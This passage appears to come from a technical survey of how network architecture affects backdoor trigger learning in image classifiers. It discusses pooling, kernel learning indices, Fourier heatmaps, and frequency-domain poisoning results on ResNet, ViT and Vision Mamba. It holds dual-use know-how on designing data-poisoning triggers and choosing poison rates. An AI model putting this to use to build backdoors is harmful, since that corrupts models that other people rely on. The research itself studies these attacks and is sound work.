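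Removing the pooling layers made accuracy much more even across frequencies. One reason is that pooling can destroy information. If a network averages a row of 32 pixels in pairs, only 16 values remain, and a pattern with 4 cycles per row then looks the same as one with 12. The averaging multiplies the 4-cycle pattern by 0.92 and the 12-cycle pattern by 0.38. A class signal with 4 cycles therefore mixes with weakened noise from the 12-cycle pattern, while a class signal with 12 cycles is itself weakened and mixes with strong noise from the 4-cycle pattern. By their theorem, the best possible accuracy after this pooling step is 79% for the 4-cycle signal and 55% for the 12-cycle signal, again with $\varepsilon=1$ and $\sigma=3$.

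A network can avoid this loss if its earlier layers filter out the noise before pooling. But it has to learn those filters, and in a simplified linear model pooling makes that slow too. The training loss is steep along the frequencies that pooling preserves and shallow along those it suppresses. The learning rate has to be small enough for the steep directions, so a signal in a shallow direction takes many steps to learn.

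Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also found a way to rank directions without any training. They took untrained networks with random weights and computed

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_x f(x)\,\nabla_x f(x)^\top\right]$$

which describes how strongly the output $f$ responds to small changes along each direction. The eigenvectors of this matrix, sorted from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, are their estimate of the network's "neural anisotropy directions". Accuracy on the artificial data fell steadily along this ranking, which it had not done along image frequency. For ResNet-18, the leading directions each combine many separate frequencies, so no ordering from smooth to jagged could reproduce the ranking. *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?* (2021) later showed that the neural tangent kernel at initialization can account for these directions, even though real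 networks perform differently from their kernel approximations.

An experiment on CIFAR-10 comes closer to a backdoor. It replaced the content of every training image along two consecutive directions of the ranking with values of $\pm0.05$ that encoded the correct class. This is in effect a separate, very weak trigger for each class at a poison rate of 100%. When the code was placed along the first directions, a ResNet-18 did very badly on ordinary test images, evidently because it had learned little besides the code. The network classified ordinary images almost as well as usual when the code was placed along the last directions.

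The size of the code was the same each time, so the ranking seems to predict which features a network learns. But the researchers measured only accuracy on clean images. That accuracy could also depend on how much photographs naturally vary along each direction, since this variation returns at test time and can cause errors in a network that relies on the code.

### Functions of nearby pixels

How fast a very wide fully connected network learns a function depends only on the function's frequency. In a convolutional network, the speed also depends on how far apart the relevant pixels are.

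*Eigenspace Restructuring* (Xiao, 2021) measures a function's frequency by its degree, the number of input values it multiplies together. For a network with $d$ inputs, the number of training steps needed to learn a function grows as $d^{L}$, where $L$ is the function's learning index. In a fully connected network, $L$ equals the degree. In a convolutional network, $L$ is the sum of a degree term, which is lower when filters are small, and a distance term. The distance term is the length of the shortest tree of connections that joins the relevant inputs to the output.

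The table applies this to a convolutional network whose layers repeatedly merge neighbouring positions and whose first-layer filters each cover a window of $d^{1/4}$ inputs.

| Function | Steps, convolutional | Steps, fully connected |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | $d$ | $d$ |
| Degree 2, inputs in one window | $d^{5/4}$ | $d^2$ |
| Degree 2, inputs far apart | $d^2$ | $d^2$ |
| Degree 5, inputs in one window | $d^2$ | $d^5$ |

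With 256 inputs, $d^2$ is about 65,000 and $d^5$ is about a trillion. These are growth rates for large $d$, not literal step counts, but Xiao found a similar pattern in trained networks with 256 inputs. A fully connected network with four hidden layers learned the test functions of degree 1 and 2 but not those of higher degree. A convolutional network with small filters learned a degree-5 function of inputs within one window. It learned this function before a product of two distant inputs, although the theory ranks the two as equally hard.

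Geifman, Galun and colleagues (2022), in *On the Spectral Bias of Convolutional Neural Tangent and Gaussian Process Kernels*, reached a similar conclusion by bounding the kernel's eigenvalues. They state explicitly that they mean function frequency, not image frequency. In one numerical example with four pixels, they examined a related kernel that describes training only the last layer. Doubling a function's frequency made it about 50 times slower to learn if it varied with one pixel, and about 2,900 times slower if it varied with all four. For a fully connected network, the factor was between about 3,000 and 5,400 however many pixels were involved. (That example used two colour channels instead of three, so only the pattern is comparable.)

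They also trained convolutional networks of moderate size and counted the training steps needed to reach a fixed error. The number of steps grew with frequency at a rate between their theoretical bounds. Functions of two adjacent pixels took fewer steps to learn than functions of two pixels with a gap between them.

### Why a small patch is easy

A detector for a patch trigger needs to combine only a few neighbouring pixels, while a detector for a blended trigger combines pixels from across the image. For a purely linear detector, the learning index is 1 in both cases. Xiao's main results are for networks without pooling, so this agrees with Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues' finding that accuracy evened out when they removed pooling.

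The difference appears once the detector is nonlinear. In Seddik and Seddik's small model, the useful feature was the square of the trigger score,

$$(v\cdot x)^2=\sum_{i,j}v_iv_j\,x_ix_j$$

which is a sum of products of two inputs. If the trigger fits within one window, every product has an index of $5/4$. If it covers the whole input evenly, about three quarters of the products combine inputs that the network in the table joins only at the very end, and these have an index of 2. With 256 inputs, that is roughly 1,000 steps against 65,000. This could be part of the reason why, in the experiments of Tajalli and colleagues, a patch succeeded more often than a blended trigger with almost twice its norm.

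The same theory suggests why sharp edges don't make a trigger hard to learn. A bright corner is a poor trigger because many photographs have one, so a reliable detector may have to check for a particular arrangement of light and dark pixels. This requires a function of higher degree, which a convolutional network can learn fairly easily when the pixels are close together.

These theorems may not hold for real triggers, because both theories assume very wide networks and evenly spread inputs, and neither covers the small number of poisoned examples. Geifman and colleagues also rescale each pixel's colour values to a vector of length 1. This removes brightness and makes white and grey identical, so a white square on a grey wall would disappear.

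### Fourier heatmaps

A trained network can be tested for its response to each image frequency directly. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, did this with a Fourier heatmap. They take a pattern $U_{i,j}$ that has norm 1 and contains only the frequency $(i,j)$, and add it to clean validation images with a fixed strength $\tau$ and a random sign:

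$$\tilde x=x\pm\tau\,U_{i,j}$$

The heatmap shows the network's error rate on the altered images for each $(i,j)$. A high value means a small change at that frequency often causes a mistake.

A heatmap depends on the training data and the training method as well as the architecture. According to *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023), the main contrast Yin and others found was between ordinarily trained convolutional networks, which are sensitive to all but the low frequencies, and adversarially trained networks, which are sensitive to low frequencies. Adversarial training uses images altered to cause mistakes.

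Hammoud and Ghanem (2021), in *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain*, tested whether a heatmap predicts which triggers work. They trained a ResNet-18 on clean ImageNet data, computed its heatmap and selected the frequencies to which the network was most sensitive. They poisoned images by replacing the Fourier coefficients at those frequencies with fixed values, then trained a new network. For comparison, they repeated this with random frequencies and with those to which the first network was least sensitive.

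| Frequencies in the trigger | PSNR | Success at 1% poison rate | Success at 2% poison rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most sensitive | 47.26 | 87.74% | 98.01% |
| Random, first set | 47.62 | 53.91% | 60.49% |
| Random, second set | 46.62 | 56.88% | 66.11% |
| Least sensitive, first set | 51.23 | 22.58% | 55.96% |
| Least sensitive, second set | 31.23 | 0.31% | 92.81% |

The comparison with random frequencies is the fairest because the energy of those triggers was within about 16% of the most sensitive trigger's. The most sensitive frequencies did better than the random ones by more than 30 percentage points at both poison rates. But they also made up about 2% of all frequencies, compared with about 0.5% for the random sets, so the advantage could partly come from spreading the trigger over more coefficients.

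The results for the least sensitive frequencies are much harder to interpret. The first set had 40% of the energy of the most sensitive trigger, which could explain some of its lower success. The second had about 40 times the energy. Its failure at a poison rate of 1% seems to support the heatmap strongly, but at 2% it succeeded 93% of the time, far more often than the random sets.

Such jumps also occur with sensitive frequencies. At a poison rate of 0.5%, the trigger made from the most sensitive frequencies succeeded only 0.17% of the time. Each trigger seems to have a threshold poison rate below which the network hardly learns it, and a single failure near that threshold is weak evidence without repeated runs.

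### Sensitivity compared with frequency

Hammoud and Ghanem's ImageNet test cannot separate the effect of sensitivity from the effect of image frequency. They note that the random and least sensitive sets of frequencies generally included low ones. Ordinary networks are least sensitive to low frequencies, so choosing sensitive frequencies may mostly be a way of avoiding smooth triggers. The test did not include a trigger made of high frequencies chosen without a heatmap.

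If the details of each network's heatmap mattered, a trigger designed for one network should work less well on another. To check this, they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with triggers designed for other networks:

| Network the trigger was designed for | Success at 0.1% | Success at 0.4% | Success at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 1.54% | 85.05% | 99.44% |
| ResNet-34 | 35.82% | 95.16% | 98.46% |
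| WideResNet-34 | 2.86% | 93.63% | 99.12% |
| VGG19 | 50.77% | 95.16% | 96.92% |

At the two lower poison rates, every borrowed trigger did better than the one designed for ResNet-18. The paper doesn't report the strength of the borrowed triggers on this network, so the ranking is uncertain. Even so, the useful information in a heatmap is probably common to many networks and may come largely from the data. Photographs vary little at high frequencies, which could make networks sensitive to changes at those frequencies and quick to learn triggers there.

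The architecture had a larger effect on how much poisoned data an attack needed. With each network's own trigger, a poison rate of 0.2% on CIFAR-10 gave a success rate of 97% for WideResNet-34, 96% for DenseNet-121, 72% for ResNet-18 and 0.4% for VGG19. At 1%, VGG19 reached 99%. The triggers used different numbers of frequencies, so these figures reflect differences in both the networks and the triggers.

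Sensitivity probably predicts trigger learning somewhat better than image frequency does. The best evidence comes from untrained networks, which gave the correct ranking of the artificial tasks when frequency did not. There is little evidence for using a heatmap of a trained clean model as a predictor. A better test would compare triggers with the same image frequency and norm but different sensitivity, and count the training steps needed to learn each one.

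### Vision transformers and Vision Mamba

A vision transformer cuts an image into square tiles, applies the same linear map to each tile and then combines information across tiles through attention. The linear map can undo any rotation of the pixels within a tile, so part of the symmetry argument still holds. If the tiles don't overlap and have an even width, the brightness shift and the checkerboard each look the same in every tile. The sign flip that turns one into the other is therefore also the same in every tile, so a transformer should learn both triggers equally fast under the same conditions as a fully connected network would, even with Adam.

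The argument does not cover patterns that change from tile to tile, such as a slow fade across the picture. It also does not account for the spectrum of photographs, which could explain why removing the low frequencies from Rao and colleagues' patch trigger made it work better in a vision transformer.

Vision Mamba also cuts the image into tiles, but reads them one after another and keeps a running summary, the hidden state:

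$$h_i=A_ih_{i-1}+B_ix_i$$

Here $x_i$ is tile $i$, and $A_i$ controls how much of the earlier state remains. Wu and Zhang (2025), in *BadViM*, argue that this makes small patches less effective as triggers, because the effect of a single tile gradually fades, while a trigger that covers the whole image renews its effect at every step. If $A_i$ were always 0.95, for example, a change in one tile would shrink to about 4% of its size after 64 more tiles.

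But $A_i$ depends on the input and the network learns how to set it, so training on poisoned data could lead the network to retain the trigger. Vision Mamba also processes the tiles in both directions, so a tile near the start of one pass is near the end of the other.

*BadViM* builds its triggers from the frequencies to which the model is most sensitive. The attack succeeded at least 98% of the time on CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, against ResNet-18, Vision Mamba, the related model VMamba, and MambaOut, which lacks the hidden state used in Vision Mamba and VMamba. These rates are too close to 100% to show a difference between architectures. The attacker also controls all of training and adds a loss term that pulls the hidden states of triggered images towards those of the target class.

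Wu and Zhang did not try random or insensitive frequencies, so the high success rates don't show that sensitivity helped. Wu and Zhang suggest that the sensitive frequencies are often low to middle, which would differ from the usual result for convolutional networks, but they don't report success rates by frequency band.
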